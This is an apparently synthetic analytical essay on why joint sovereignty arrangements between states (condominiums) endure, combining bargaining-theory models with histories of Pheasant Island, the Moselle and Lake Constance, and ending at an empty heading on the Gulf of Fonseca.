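# Why some condominiums between states last: low stakes, buffer value or good rules

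## What a condominium is, and the explanations for why some last

In international law, a condominium is a territory over which two or more states, called its partners, hold sovereignty jointly, without dividing it. Pheasant Island, which covers less than a hectare in the Bidasoa river between France and Spain, is one of the simplest examples. Both countries own all of it and take turns running it, Spain from February to July and France from August to January.

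The idea of a condominium comes from Roman private law, under which several people could own a thing together in undivided shares and any of them could forbid a use that harmed the rest. European statesmen used it most often between the early nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, first to settle frontiers after the Napoleonic wars and later to settle colonial claims. Joel Samuels's *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice* (2008) divides condominiums into frontier ones, which border all of the partners, and colonial ones, which lie far from them.

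Sharing an inhabited territory takes much more arranging than sharing Pheasant Island. The partners have to settle whose citizens the inhabitants are, which courts try them, who collects the taxes and who commands the police. They also need a way to reach decisions when they disagree, since no government has authority over them.

### Arrangements that look similar

Lawyers and historians have often used the word "condominium" loosely. In a coimperium, two or more states jointly govern a territory that belongs to somebody else. Samuels's example is the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945, in which the occupying powers were caretakers rather than owners because Germany had surrendered without ceasing to exist as a state. Rossi's *Jura novit curia?* recounts that the jurist Hans Kelsen instead classed occupied Germany as a condominium, on the ground that the old political order had ended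 and the new one would owe nothing to it. Morrison's *Condominium and Coimperium* (2012) covers the two closely related ideas in a single encyclopedia entry.

Under a mandate, unlike a condominium, nobody held sovereignty, which the judge Arnold McNair described as "in abeyance". After the First World War, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, entrusted each territory taken from the defeated powers to a governing state, which answered to the League and had to develop the territory until it could stand alone. In a protectorate, the protected territory remains a state and signs away some of its powers by treaty.

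Andorra is a co-principality, a state headed jointly by two princes: the president of France and the bishop of Urgell in Catalonia. It needs a category of its own because the bishop's rights never passed to Spain, so one of the two partners is not a state. It still belongs in any comparison because two outside authorities have shared it for longer than almost any pair of states has shared a territory.

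These distinctions change which successes and failures count. Lists of failed condominiums often include Samoa, which Germany, Britain and the United States ran together for ten years, but Samuels calls it a false condominium because none of the three held sovereignty there. A strict definition therefore excludes both Samoa and Andorra, the most impressive success.

### How long they lasted

| Territory | Who shared it | Dates | Length | Outcome |
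|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra (co-principality) | Bishop of Urgell and the counts of Foix, whose rights passed to the French crown and then the French state | From 1278 | 748 years so far | Became fully independent in 1993 and kept both princes |
| Pheasant Island | France and Spain | From 1659 | 367 years so far | Continues |
| Neutral Moresnet | Prussia and the Netherlands, with Belgium replacing the Netherlands from 1830 | 1816–1919 | 103 years | Germany annexed it in 1915; Belgium received it in 1919 |
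| New Hebrides | Britain and France | 1906–1980 | 74 years | Independence, as Vanuatu |
| Samoa (joint protectorate) | Germany, Britain and the United States | 1889–1899 | 10 years | Partition |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Austria and Prussia | 1864–1866 | 2 years | Prussia took it after a war with Austria |

The number of years a condominium lasts is a crude measure of its durability, because it can run for a century simply because nothing tests it. War between the partners is a harder test. The sharing of Moresnet did not survive the German invasion of Belgium. In Cyprus, the Byzantine emperor and the Umayyad caliph agreed in 688 to split the island's taxes, and the arrangement lasted some three hundred years while the two sides fought almost constantly on the mainland.

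A change in the territory's value, meaning the revenue, security or prestige it gives its holder, also tests a condominium. The value may fall, as when a mine runs out, or rise, as when a poor valley grows rich.

A condominium that survives may no longer be the arrangement its partners set up. Andorra still has its two princes, but they now preside over a parliamentary democracy with its own constitution. Britain and Egypt nominally ruled Sudan together for more than half a century, and both flags flew there, but the British made the decisions. The Sudan condominium lasted longer than Samoa's, but it was hardly an example of shared rule.

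### Why some might last

The simplest explanation is that neither partner wanted the territory much. If its value is small, or shrinks after the sharing begins, neither has a reason to defect, meaning to take more than its agreed share by force or stealth. In the extreme case of mutual irrelevance, neither cares enough to cheat or to end the arrangement. A territory that grew much richer and stayed shared would count against this explanation, as would a worthless one over which the partners fell out.

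A condominium may also last because of its buffer value, even when the partners care a great deal about the territory. Each may gain mainly from keeping the other from holding it alone. If so, sharing should come under strain once the partners stop fearing each other, because that benefit is gone. A condominium that continued unchanged after old enemies became allies would be only weak evidence against this explanation, since habit can keep a harmless arrangement going long after it has lost its purpose.

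Some shared places may have survived as neutral ground, where envoys could meet without either side appearing as the other's guest. That would explain a shared river island better than a shared mining village. The explanation is much weaker if the sharing continued for centuries after the meetings stopped, or if places with no diplomatic use lasted just as long.

Samuels argues that distant colonial condominiums have generally outlasted frontier ones, because partners who share a border with the territory face daily trouble over crossings, currency and nationality. The table above gives this little support, since its three longest-lived cases all lie on the partners' own borders, and Samoa, thousands of miles from Berlin and London, lasted a decade. Samuels even cites Andorra as an excellent example of his point, although it had been a co-principality for more than seven centuries when it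 became independent.

One explanation is that condominiums last when their rules are simple. A rule such as equal halves or turns in office leaves little to interpret, so each side can see at once whether the other has broken it. But some complicated arrangements seem to have lasted, and some simple ones seem to have collapsed. The New Hebrides had two police forces, two official languages and a joint court, and survived as a condominium for 74 years. In Schleswig-Holstein, Austria administered one duchy and Prussia the other, but this very simple arrangement collapsed.

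The remaining factor is the stakes, meaning what a partner would gain by taking sole control beyond what sharing already gives it. Even a rich territory can have low stakes if each partner already gets most of what it wants from the place, or would lose more by seizing the rest than it would gain. Explaining a condominium's survival by low stakes is circular if the only evidence that the stakes were low is that nobody defected. The explanation can be tested only if someone estimates the gain separately, from revenues, military position and the likely losses in a fight. It would then be refuted if a partner could have seized a valuable territory with few losses but for generations did not.

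### Relic or bad planning

Most international lawyers have thought poorly of condominiums. In the *Encyclopedia of Public International Law* (1992), Schneider described them as relics of the feudal age or "patently inadequate anomalies", and wrote that those of the twentieth century were only ever stopgaps. He also thought the cases varied too much to support any general rules. The Dutch lawyer J.H.W. Verzijl called condominiums "peculiar and exceptional".

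Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the leading international lawyers of the twentieth century, thought legal theory allowed a permanent condominium but doubted that one was likely in practice. He argued that only states on terms of understanding and co-operation could run one, and that between such states "solutions more simple than a condominium will be found in the first instance".

The Carter Center's *Approaches to Solving Territorial Conflicts* (2010) gives good support to the claim that friendly states can co-operate without a condominium. They sign joint development agreements for oil and gas, grant a landlocked neighbour a transport corridor, or regulate a shared river or pasture together. These arrangements give them the practical benefit and put off the question of who is sovereign. The study also suggests why states might sometimes want a condominium anyway. Governments hate to be seen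 losing land, for the sake of their reputation and popularity at home more than for what the land yields, and sharing it lets both governments avoid that.

Lauterpacht's argument overlooks the possibility that partners are neither friends nor active enemies over a particular place, but don't care much about it. A clumsy arrangement can then last because no one bothers to replace it.

The best modern evidence against the view that condominiums are relics is the Gulf of Fonseca, an inlet on the Pacific coast of Central America. In 1992 a chamber of the International Court of Justice ruled that El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua held its waters in joint sovereignty, apart from a three-mile strip along each coast. Samuels takes the gulf as proof that states can share valuable things, since fish and minerals were at stake, but the proof is weaker than he claims. The three states did not choose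 the arrangement; Rossi points out that the chamber imposed it over the objections of two of them. No one lives on the water, either. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Oda*, the Japanese judge Shigeru Oda reviewed the chamber's descriptions of the gulf, including "subject to a joint sovereignty of the three coastal States", and denied that the law of the sea supported its conclusion.

Samuels argues more broadly that the sceptics have misread the failures. Some of the failed cases were mandates or protectorates, not condominiums. Others were set up hastily after everything else had failed, and the partners treated them as temporary from the start. States in that period also thought of sovereignty as indivisible, which he believes is less true now that European governments have handed so much authority to the European Union. In his view, condominiums are not inherently doomed, and a carefully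 built one could last.

He takes his design principles from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined resources that a community shares, such as pastures, forests and irrigation water. Each user is tempted to take too much and leave the upkeep to others. Ostrom studied places where people had nonetheless managed such resources for a very long time under their own rules. They were a Swiss village with shared grazing and timber, three Japanese villages with similar commons, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She drew eight principles from these cases.

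1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules that fit the place. Limits on what people take, and duties of upkeep, suit the local conditions.
3. Collective choice. Those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring. Users, or people answerable to them, keep watch on the resource and on one another.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first offence costs little, and repeated offences cost more.
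6. Conflict resolution. The parties have a cheap and quick way of settling disputes.
7. A recognised right to organise. Outside governments leave the users free to run their own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises. Large systems work in layers, each with its own rules. On the Philippine canals, farmers on a small branch have different problems from those of everyone who depends on the main diversion works, and rules at one level fail without rules at the others.

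Samuels thinks all eight may be indispensable to a condominium and adds several requirements from the historical cases. The partners must have equal authority, because in Sudan and in Trieste, the Adriatic port under Allied administration after the Second World War, nobody could check the dominant party. Laws should be public, the partners should carry them out jointly, and local people should run local matters. Outside states or organisations should sit above the partners to hear disputes and deter them from leaving, and ideally outside pressure should force the partners to negotiate in the first place. He also recommends shared ideology, citing Schleswig-Holstein, where Austria and Prussia were both conservative monarchies, but this lesson is hard to accept because that arrangement lasted two years and ended in a war between them.

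Ostrom's villages may be only a limited guide to how states behave. Her users were few, had similar needs, followed centuries-old customs and could be fined. No court can punish a state that takes the whole of a shared territory, and graduated sanctions mean little to one that has already sent its army in. Samuels acknowledges that a condominium's rules have to cover far more of life than a pasture's do, but the lack of an enforcer seems the bigger difference. To make up for it, he proposes that outside states supply the incentives, which works only if those states care enough to act.

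### The selection problem

Even a perfect record of every condominium would be a skewed sample, because states choose which territories to share. If they share only territories they hardly want, the condominiums that failed and those that lasted will all have had low stakes, and any difference between them will seem to come from rules, geography or luck. A researcher could conclude from these cases that good rules make sharing last, but the same rules might be useless for a territory both states badly want. Careful rules may also be a symptom of good relations, since partners who get on well enough to write a detailed treaty might have shared peacefully under a bad one.

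Samuels runs into the problem at several points. He notes that recent proposals for condominiums have concerned only the most extreme disputes, such as Gibraltar and the West Bank, and that almost none has received serious attention, as one would expect if high stakes keep states from sharing at all. He excludes Canton and Enderbury, two Pacific atolls that Britain and the United States shared from 1939 to 1979, because neither power was interested in governing them. That makes sense in a study of how to govern shared territory, but it leaves out the kind of case in which indifference might fully explain why sharing lasts. He also chooses to apply his model to the Kuril Islands, which Russia and Japan dispute, partly because passions there run lower than in other disputes.

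This objection is weakest for condominiums where the stakes changed after the partners had committed, or where rivals shared something both clearly wanted.

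## When sharing pays better than seizing

The bargaining theory of war offers a way to estimate the stakes in a condominium without inferring them from its survival. The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its standard statement in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the outcome, both would have done better by agreeing on a similar division beforehand. Fearon tries to explain why states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

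In his example, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

### How much value equal halves can bear

Suppose two partners share a territory worth V and each takes half. One of them could try to seize all of it. The attempt would succeed with probability p and cost c whether it succeeded or not, and if it failed the other partner would get everything. Seizing is worth pV − c on average and sharing is worth V/2, so the partner has no reason to defect as long as

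(p − ½)V ≤ c.

Suppose a partner has a 0.7 chance of seizing the territory successfully, and trying costs it 10. If the territory is worth 30, seizing yields 11 on average and sharing equally yields 15. If it is worth 100, seizing yields 60 and sharing equally yields only 50, so the partner will be tempted to seize unless its share is at least 60 per cent. The two options are equally good when the territory is worth 50.

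The weaker partner also has to prefer sharing. If a fight costs it 10 as well, and it would win with probability 0.3, these are the divisions that tempt neither side:

| Value of the territory | Equal half | Seizing, for the stronger partner | Stronger partner's share that tempts neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 11 | 37% to 100% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% to 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 60% to 80% |
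| 1,000 | 500 | 690 | 69% to 71% |

When a territory is worth little, the partners can pick a crude sharing rule, such as equal halves, and keep it while their relative strength shifts. For a territory worth 1,000, the same rule works only if the partners are almost exactly matched, or if they renegotiate whenever their odds of winning change. Fearon makes the same point by measuring the costs of war relative to what there is to win. Two states that have little to gain from beating each other, and so barely matter to each other, have high costs in his sense even if neither expects much damage.

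A rich territory could also stay shared under this condition. If p is exactly ½, the left-hand side is zero, so an equal split holds whatever the territory is worth.

That result depends on both partners judging the odds correctly. If the territory is worth 100 and each believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each wants at least 60, and no division can satisfy both. If the territory is worth 30, each wants only 11, so they can go on sharing despite the mistake. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The same arithmetic applies when both partners judge the odds correctly but whoever attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning, so the advantage of surprise makes a valuable territory dangerous to share, even between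 equals.

Buffer value raises the limit on how valuable a territory can be before an equal split stops lasting. Suppose that each partner gains 10 from the other not holding the territory alone. A partner that tries to seize it and fails loses this benefit, because its rival then holds the territory. With a 0.3 chance of failure, the expected loss is 3, and the limit rises from 50 to 65. Sometimes even a successful seizure destroys the buffer, because the two armies then face each other across a common border. The partner then loses the whole 10 whether it succeeds or fails, and the limit rises to 100.

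### Why low value is not enough

So far each partner has chosen only once, but in practice partners choose again every year, and one that takes everything this year may get nothing next year. Game theorists represent how much a partner values future gains with a discount factor, which is the value today of a payment due next year as a fraction of the same payment made now. A partner with a discount factor of 0.9 is patient, while one with 0.3 cares mostly about the present.

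Suppose that a defector takes the whole of V once, after which sharing collapses and it gets nothing more. With a discount factor of δ, sharing for ever is worth V/2 + δV/2 + δ²V/2 + …, or V/(2(1 − δ)). This is at least as good as V whenever δ is ½ or more. V cancels out, so the patience needed to sustain sharing doesn't depend on how valuable the territory is.

A territory's low value starts to favour sharing when defecting brings a loss that does not shrink with that value, such as a damaged relationship with the other partner. Suppose an impatient partner has a discount factor of 0.4 and would lose 10 in goodwill by defecting. If the territory is worth 30 a period, sharing is worth 25 to that partner and defecting 20. If it is worth 100, sharing is worth about 83 and defecting 90. Sharing is the better choice only when the territory is worth less than 60 a period.

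The same goes for the costs of fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) assumes in most of his models that war destroys a fixed fraction of the disputed prize. On that assumption, a partner with a 0.7 chance of winning prefers an equal split only if fighting would destroy at least two-sevenths of the territory's value, whatever the territory is worth. Whether a poor territory is safe therefore depends on whether the costs of seizing it shrink with its value. A war between two large armies costs much the same whether the prize is a province or a sandbank, but a sandbank may cost almost nothing to occupy if the other side doesn't respond.

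Repetition also helps less when a seizure is permanent. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they cannot rely on the threat of retaliation, because the victim would be dead. If seizing a condominium settles its ownership permanently, patience makes defection more attractive, since a patient partner puts more weight on future years of sole control. With a discount factor of 0.9, a territory that yields 5 a year is worth 50 in total, and in the earlier example it is already at the limit.

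Most condominiums fall somewhere between these two models. A state that loses its half of a border valley still exists, and can close its ports to the other partner or side with that partner's enemies. Because this retaliation does the same harm however small the territory, it probably protects small territories better than anything the partners could do inside them.

### When one partner is growing stronger

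A division that suits both partners now can fail because of what they expect to happen later. Suppose they will share a territory for three periods, and a fight at any point costs each side 10 and settles ownership for the remaining periods. One partner has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 0.1 after the first period.

If the territory yields 100 a period, the declining partner can expect 140 from fighting at once (a 0.5 chance of 300, less the cost of 10). If it waits, the rising partner can offer it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, the declining partner could expect only 10 from fighting (a 0.1 chance of 200, less the same cost), so the rising partner need give it no more than 10 over the last two periods combined. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110, and the declining partner attacks.

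Continuing to share equally would have given each partner 150 over the three periods, instead of the 140 each expects from a war. But the rising partner cannot credibly promise to keep sharing equally once it is stronger. This commitment problem can arise without malice or misunderstanding. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

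Now suppose the territory yields 10 a period. Fighting at once is worth 5 to the declining partner, and equal sharing throughout is worth 15. The rising partner's promise to keep sharing is also credible, because in the second period that partner would get 8 by fighting and 10 by continuing to share. The power shift is as large as before, but the rising partner no longer gains by exploiting it.

Who makes the offers also matters. In Fearon's model the rising side does. In Powell's version the declining side does, and it has to leave the rising side only as much as that side could win by fighting. In the example, when the territory yields 100 a period, waiting is then worth up to 130 to the declining side. That is still less than the 140 it would get by attacking, but the gap is much smaller. Attacking is better than waiting only if the territory yields more than about 67 a period, compared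 with 20 when the rising side makes the offers.

Powell's general rule for these cases is that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. At 100 a period, the amount the rising partner could secure grows by 30, from 140 to 170, while peace saves the two partners only 20. At 10 a period, that amount grows by 3, from 5 to 8, which is less than the 20 saved.

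The sharing itself may cause the shift, since territory can be a source of military power. Fearon cites the islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin demanded in 1939. Finland refused, partly because its leaders expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes a danger when one concession changes them sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might. Two rivals might therefore prefer to share such a place, since any partition would give the pass to one of them.

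A rising partner can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. Under that practice, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Slow shifts in power are easier to manage because the partners can adjust their shares as they go. The shifts Powell describes come from sources such as unequal economic growth, and a new technology such as advanced AI might cause a faster one.

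### Goods that seem impossible to divide

This argument assumes that the partners can divide the territory's value in any proportion. Some things, such as a throne or a holy site, seem to allow no compromise, so there may be no division that both sides would accept without fighting. Fearon accepts this as a logically possible cause of war but doubts that it explains many wars. One side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue, and the two can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

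In his view, the real obstacle is usually domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, probably nobody thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, and no public would have accepted it. A condominium allows a similar compromise over land, because the partners can take turns or split revenue instead of one side taking everything. Governments that fear being seen to lose land, as the Carter Center study described them, have good reason to want that.

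Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. If two partners with a 0.7 and a 0.3 chance of winning fought over a territory worth 100 that cannot be split, the war might be worth 60 to the stronger partner and 20 to the weaker. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 70 and 30 because it avoids the losses from fighting, so both prefer the lottery. But if the stronger partner loses the draw, it has nothing and can still start a war worth 60 to it. Powell concludes that the partners have a commitment problem, because a deal that both prefer to war always exists but they have difficulty keeping to it.

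Some scholars reply that leaders can make territory indivisible by justifying their claims in terms that rule out recognising anybody else's. Powell grants that states may bargain harder over some kinds of land, but denies that this explains war. His argument is sound if states could use a lottery to decide who gets the land, but it is less useful for understanding a government that would fall if it proposed one.

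Taking turns gives a condominium an advantage over a lottery here, because a partner that is out of office this year still has next year's turn to lose.

### What the record of territorial claims shows

The theory predicts that states will fight more over valuable land, other things being equal. The Issue Correlates of War project provides good evidence because it records disagreements between states whether or not they led to violence.

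Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Bones of Contention*, used 191 territorial claims, each between a pair of states, in the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. They scored each claim from 0 to 12. Each state contributed up to six points, one for each of these features:

- the land is part of its homeland, not a colony;
- the land is on the mainland, not an island;
- the state has held it within the past two centuries;
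- it may contain valuable resources;
- it is in a strategic location;
- the state has an ethnic, religious or other identity tie to it.

The researchers found 205 occasions on which a state threatened or used force over one of these claims, and 1,004 peaceful attempts to settle or manage them. They estimated how the score affected the chance of either kind of event in a given year. Their model also covered disputes over rivers and maritime zones, and it accounted for the states' relative power, their recent disputes and whether both were democracies.

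The yearly chance of a threat or use of force over a territorial claim rose with the value of the land, from 1.0 per cent at a score of 0 to 4.9 per cent at 12. If those rates stayed constant for fifty years, a claim to the least valuable land would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing without any threat or use of force, and a claim to the most valuable about 8 per cent. The yearly chance of a peaceful attempt to settle the claim also rose, from 7.4 to 16.7 per cent, but proportionally less.

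This supports only indirectly the view that valuable territory is harder to share, because the cases were rival claims to land rather than working condominiums, and the score is based on a checklist rather than revenue. Some items on the checklist also reflect more than value. Homeland territory on the mainland is usually closer to the claimant's army than a distant island, so it may be easier to fight over as well as more valuable.

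Other results fit less neatly with the simple model, in which equal strength makes equal halves safe. Conflict was more likely between evenly matched states, at 3.9 per cent a year, than where one side held nearly all the power, at 1.8 per cent. The two are compatible because a claim usually begins with one state holding land that the other wants, and a much weaker claimant has little hope of taking it. In a condominium, each partner already has its half. The study also found that one recent militarised dispute more than doubled the yearly risk of another, from 2.1 to 5.0 per cent, so a single attempt at defection may do lasting damage.

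Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, found that claims to land valued for reasons such as history, identity or sacred sites were more likely to lead to militarised disputes and wars. To their surprise, states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over such land. This counts against the idea that emotional attachment makes land impossible to share.

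The strongest challenge comes from *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022), which argues that the material or ethnic value of land largely fails to explain attempts at conquest since 1945. Many of these attempts were for very small areas, and the motive was often to be seen taking them, with military officers hoping to advance their careers. Similarly, in Powell's theory, a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. A government or army may therefore have more to gain from seizing a shared territory than its state does, so revenue alone is a poor guide to the stakes.

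Small places can also be easy to take. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that states now tend to seize small regions and then try to avoid a war, choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison because these carry less risk. In the condition above, c falls along with V. An empty, unguarded island that two states share is worth little, but the losses from taking it would also be small unless the other state contested the seizure. If neither state ever tries to take the island, its low value cannot fully explain why.

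## Pheasant Island and other shared places where no one lives

France or Spain could seize Pheasant Island in an afternoon, since it has no inhabitants or garrison. It covers 6,820 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. According to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, it is mostly trees, with a monument to the 1659 treaty, and the public can see it only from the river banks.

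The island costs money to maintain. The river Bidassoa wears it away, and by 1861 it had shrunk to a strip 80 metres long and 5 metres wide. A French government engineer then restored it at a cost of 20,000 francs. These figures come from *Ile de la Conférence* (Smaardijk, 2001), a summary of a study by Descheemaeker written for a mailing list about borders. France and Spain have agreed to split the upkeep, so taking sole control would probably leave either state worse off, since it would gain no revenue and would pay the whole bill instead of half.

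### When the turns began

Later treaties contradict popular accounts, which often date the six-month turns to the Treaty of the Pyrenees, negotiated on the island by French and Spanish ministers in 1659 to end a 24-year war. Bockman, for example, writes in the BBC report *The island that switches countries every six months* that the handover has been going on for more than 350 years.

France and Spain put their shared ownership of Pheasant Island in writing in the 1856 Treaty of Bayonne, which fixed the western part of their frontier. The text is in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Treaty delimiting the frontier from the mouth of the Bidassoa* (1979). Under Article 27, the island belongs to both countries *pro indiviso*, in undivided shares, and their frontier authorities prosecute offences there jointly. No article mentions the two countries taking turns to administer it. Article 9 provides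 that the island "shall continue to belong to both nations", so the negotiators evidently thought it was already shared.

France and Spain also considered dividing Pheasant Island. *世界唯一の「交代式」コンドミニウムとしての会議島* (Nakatani 2022), a Japanese study of the island's legal status, describes the drafts. The frontier commission first discussed the island in 1854, because people were taking so much gravel from it that it might disappear under the river. In 1855 France proposed undivided ownership. In January 1856 it proposed instead that each country own half, with both still paying for the upkeep. Spain replied with its own draft, and the final text went back to undivided ownership.

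France and Spain began taking turns at jurisdiction over Pheasant Island after a dispute about an arrest. On 21 May 1877 Spanish officers detained five young people from Hendaye, on the French bank, who had landed on the island without permission. France demanded their release, arguing that the treaty left open which country could try them, and proposed that each country try its own citizens. Spain replied that the police often would not know who the culprit was. If smugglers left goods on the island and vanished, for example, neither country would know whether it was supposed to investigate. Spain preferred to alternate, as the two countries already did with jurisdiction over salmon fishing.

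The talks lapsed until 1899, when the Spanish delegate proposed six-month turns. The two countries signed a convention on 27 March 1901. As Smaardijk summarises it, the right to police the island alternates every six months, but each country tries its own citizens. The country on duty tries anyone else, and each side hands over the other's citizens at once, without extradition proceedings. The Sénat's *Commission chargée de l'examen du projet de loi* (1902) contains the minutes of the French committee that examined the bill to approve the convention.

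According to Smaardijk, the convention alternates only the policing of the island, although Nakatani describes sovereignty itself as alternating. It is therefore misleading to say that the island changes country twice a year. The condominium is 170 years old, counted from its written terms, and the turns at policing are 125 years old.

The state on duty has little to do. Its navy watches the island, pursues offenders and prevents smuggling. In El Marplatense's *Isla de los Faisanes*, a former French naval commander says the two officers in charge, whom he calls viceroys, are the French navy's commander in Bordeaux and his Spanish counterpart in San Sebastián.

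### Fish, smugglers and pasture

People on the banks cared much more about the Bidassoa river than about the island. France and Spain made agreements about the river as early as 1510, and in 1856 they gave people on both banks equal rights to sail and fish. A fixed net belonging to the Spanish town of Fuenterrabía blocked boats, and France agreed to compensate the town for removing it. In 1879 the two countries divided the bay at the river's mouth into Spanish, French and common waters. They signed a fishing convention in 1886 and amended it five times before replacing it in 1959.

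The 1959 text of the *Convention concerning fishing in the Bidassoa river* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1978) is far more detailed than anything written about the island. Only residents of two Spanish and three French towns may fish. Spanish boats carry a yellow stripe, and French boats a blue or white one. In part of the bay, the Spanish may use a certain net on Mondays and Thursdays, and the French on Wednesdays and Saturdays. The convention banned netting salmon so that stocks could recover. If the authorities ever allow it again, each country will have the river to itself on alternate days, from midnight to midnight by the church clock in Irún, and the mayors will draw lots for the first day.

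Quarrels about the island itself mostly concerned smuggling. In 1877 Spanish forces prevented a French gunboat's boats from landing there. Spanish customs officers also required French vessels on the river to pull in at the island, until France objected. These disputes took 24 years to settle, and for about 20 of those years the two governments weren't negotiating.

Pheasant Island can be compared with land that local people needed, which the Treaty of Bayonne also covered. Under Article 13, France and Spain abolished nearly all the permanent arrangements for villages on both sides of the frontier to graze their animals together, because these had often harmed "tranquility and harmony on the frontier". The only two that survived rested on arbitrators' decisions from 1375 and 1556. Elsewhere, villages could sign grazing agreements for up to five years at a time. In the Aldudes, a disputed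 area, Spain kept a stretch of pasture, and the herders of a French valley received permanent grazing rights there for 8,000 francs a year.

In a single document, the same negotiators ended most of the sharing that livestock depended on but kept it for Pheasant Island and for the streams, springs and paths on the border. This is some of the best evidence that low stakes made the island easier to share. The comparison isn't exact, because the villages had shared the use of the pastures, not sovereignty over them.

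### War, and the island as a meeting place

France and Spain fought several more wars after 1659, and French armies crossed the Bidassoa into Spain in 1719, 1794 and 1823. Shared ownership survived these wars, and the negotiators of 1856 still regarded the island as belonging to both countries. But an army that could cross the river had no reason to claim a sandbank in it. The two countries have not fought a war against each other since 1823, so the condominium in its written form has never been tested by one.

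During these wars, the Basques on both sides tried harder than their kings to keep the peace, and signed what they called treaties of good correspondence. Yturbide printed several from the archives of Bayonne in *Les anciens traités de bonne correspondance*. Under the treaty of 1653, merchant ships could keep trading if they carried passports issued by the enemy's governor, and French and Spanish ships bound for the local ports were safe from capture within four leagues of them. The treaty excluded weapons and let privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) go on fighting each other. The kings ratified these treaties afterwards. The Basques renewed their treaty several times up to 1694, and it stayed in force until the wars of the French Revolution.

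A royal official reported in 1698 that the deputies of the two sides met on Pheasant Island to agree the terms. The island thus served as neutral ground while the kingdoms were at war, long after the royal ministers had left. The kings had first used it for much the same reason, because questions of protocol were holding up the peace conference of 1659. Their ministers met there 24 times.

This use probably doesn't explain why the island has stayed shared in modern times. The diplomats who decided its legal status in 1856 signed the treaty in Bayonne rather than on the island. The Moselle, discussed below, has been shared for more than two centuries without ever serving this purpose.

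But the memory of the meetings did matter. The 1856 treaty made only one island in the Bidassoa common property, the one with, in the words of Article 27, "so many historical associations common to both nations", and left the others with the nationality they already had. All the river's islands were small and of little use, so this island's history, rather than its low value, explains why France and Spain treated it differently. Once they had decided to share it, the low stakes gave neither a reason to change its mind. Smaardijk suggests that the island served as a kind of boundary marker, which would also explain why the governments paid to save it.

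### What having no inhabitants removes

Five trespassers on Pheasant Island started a 24-year argument about jurisdiction. If the island had had a village, France and Spain would have faced the same question often, along with many others.

The rule of 1901 works because everyone who visits the island comes from somewhere else, so a court can try a Frenchman as French and a Spaniard as Spanish. If children were born on the island, France and Spain would have to decide their citizenship before applying the rule to them. They would also have to choose the language of the school, the law for marriages and land sales, and the army in which young men would serve. Six-month turns would work badly for all of this, since the school and the tax office would change hands twice a year.

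A shared territory without people also has no one to demand independence. That demand ended the New Hebrides condominium, and partners can't prevent it merely by keeping their agreements with each other. Where no one lives, neither partner can gradually take over by sending settlers until its own citizens outnumber the rest. Politicians have no votes to win there, and there are no residents whose mistreatment could cause a scandal at home.

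However, Altman found that states prefer to seize places with few inhabitants. A shared place is easier to run when no one lives there, but the partners are no more willing to respect the arrangement. People also still live on the shore and make their living from the water.

### The Moselle and Lake Constance

Germany and Luxembourg share the Moselle, Sauer and Our rivers wherever they form the border. The condominium covers the water, the bridges and about fifteen islands. It dates from 1816, when Prussia agreed on a border with the Netherlands, whose king was also Grand Duke of Luxembourg.

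The river condominium between Luxembourg and Germany has been through much worse than Pheasant Island has. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars and annexed it in 1942, and while Germany held both banks, sharing the river had no practical effect. The sharing resumed when Luxembourg regained its independence. The condominium itself hardly explains this, since the Allies restored the whole country, including its share of the river.

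The stakes of owning these rivers stayed low even as the rivers became quite valuable. In the 1950s and 1960s France, Germany and Luxembourg deepened the Moselle and built locks so that large barges could reach the steelworks of Lorraine, and the dams produce electricity. But Germany would gain little by owning the whole width of the river, because Luxembourg would still hold the opposite bank and would have to consent to any new lock or dam.

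No treaty sets the borders in the main basin of Lake Constance, which lies between Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Austria and Germany consider that all three countries hold it jointly, although they give different legal reasons, and Switzerland considers that the border runs down the middle. The lake is valuable, covering 536 square kilometres and supplying drinking water to millions of people in southern Germany. Instead of settling the border, the three countries have made agreements about how they use the lake. An 1893 convention covers fishing, and later ones cover shipping and how much water each country may take.

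All three governments care about the lake's fish and water, but they can regulate both without settling who owns the lake, so sovereignty is largely irrelevant to them. If someone found oil under the middle of the lake, they would probably have to settle the question of ownership quite soon.

### The Gulf of Fonseca

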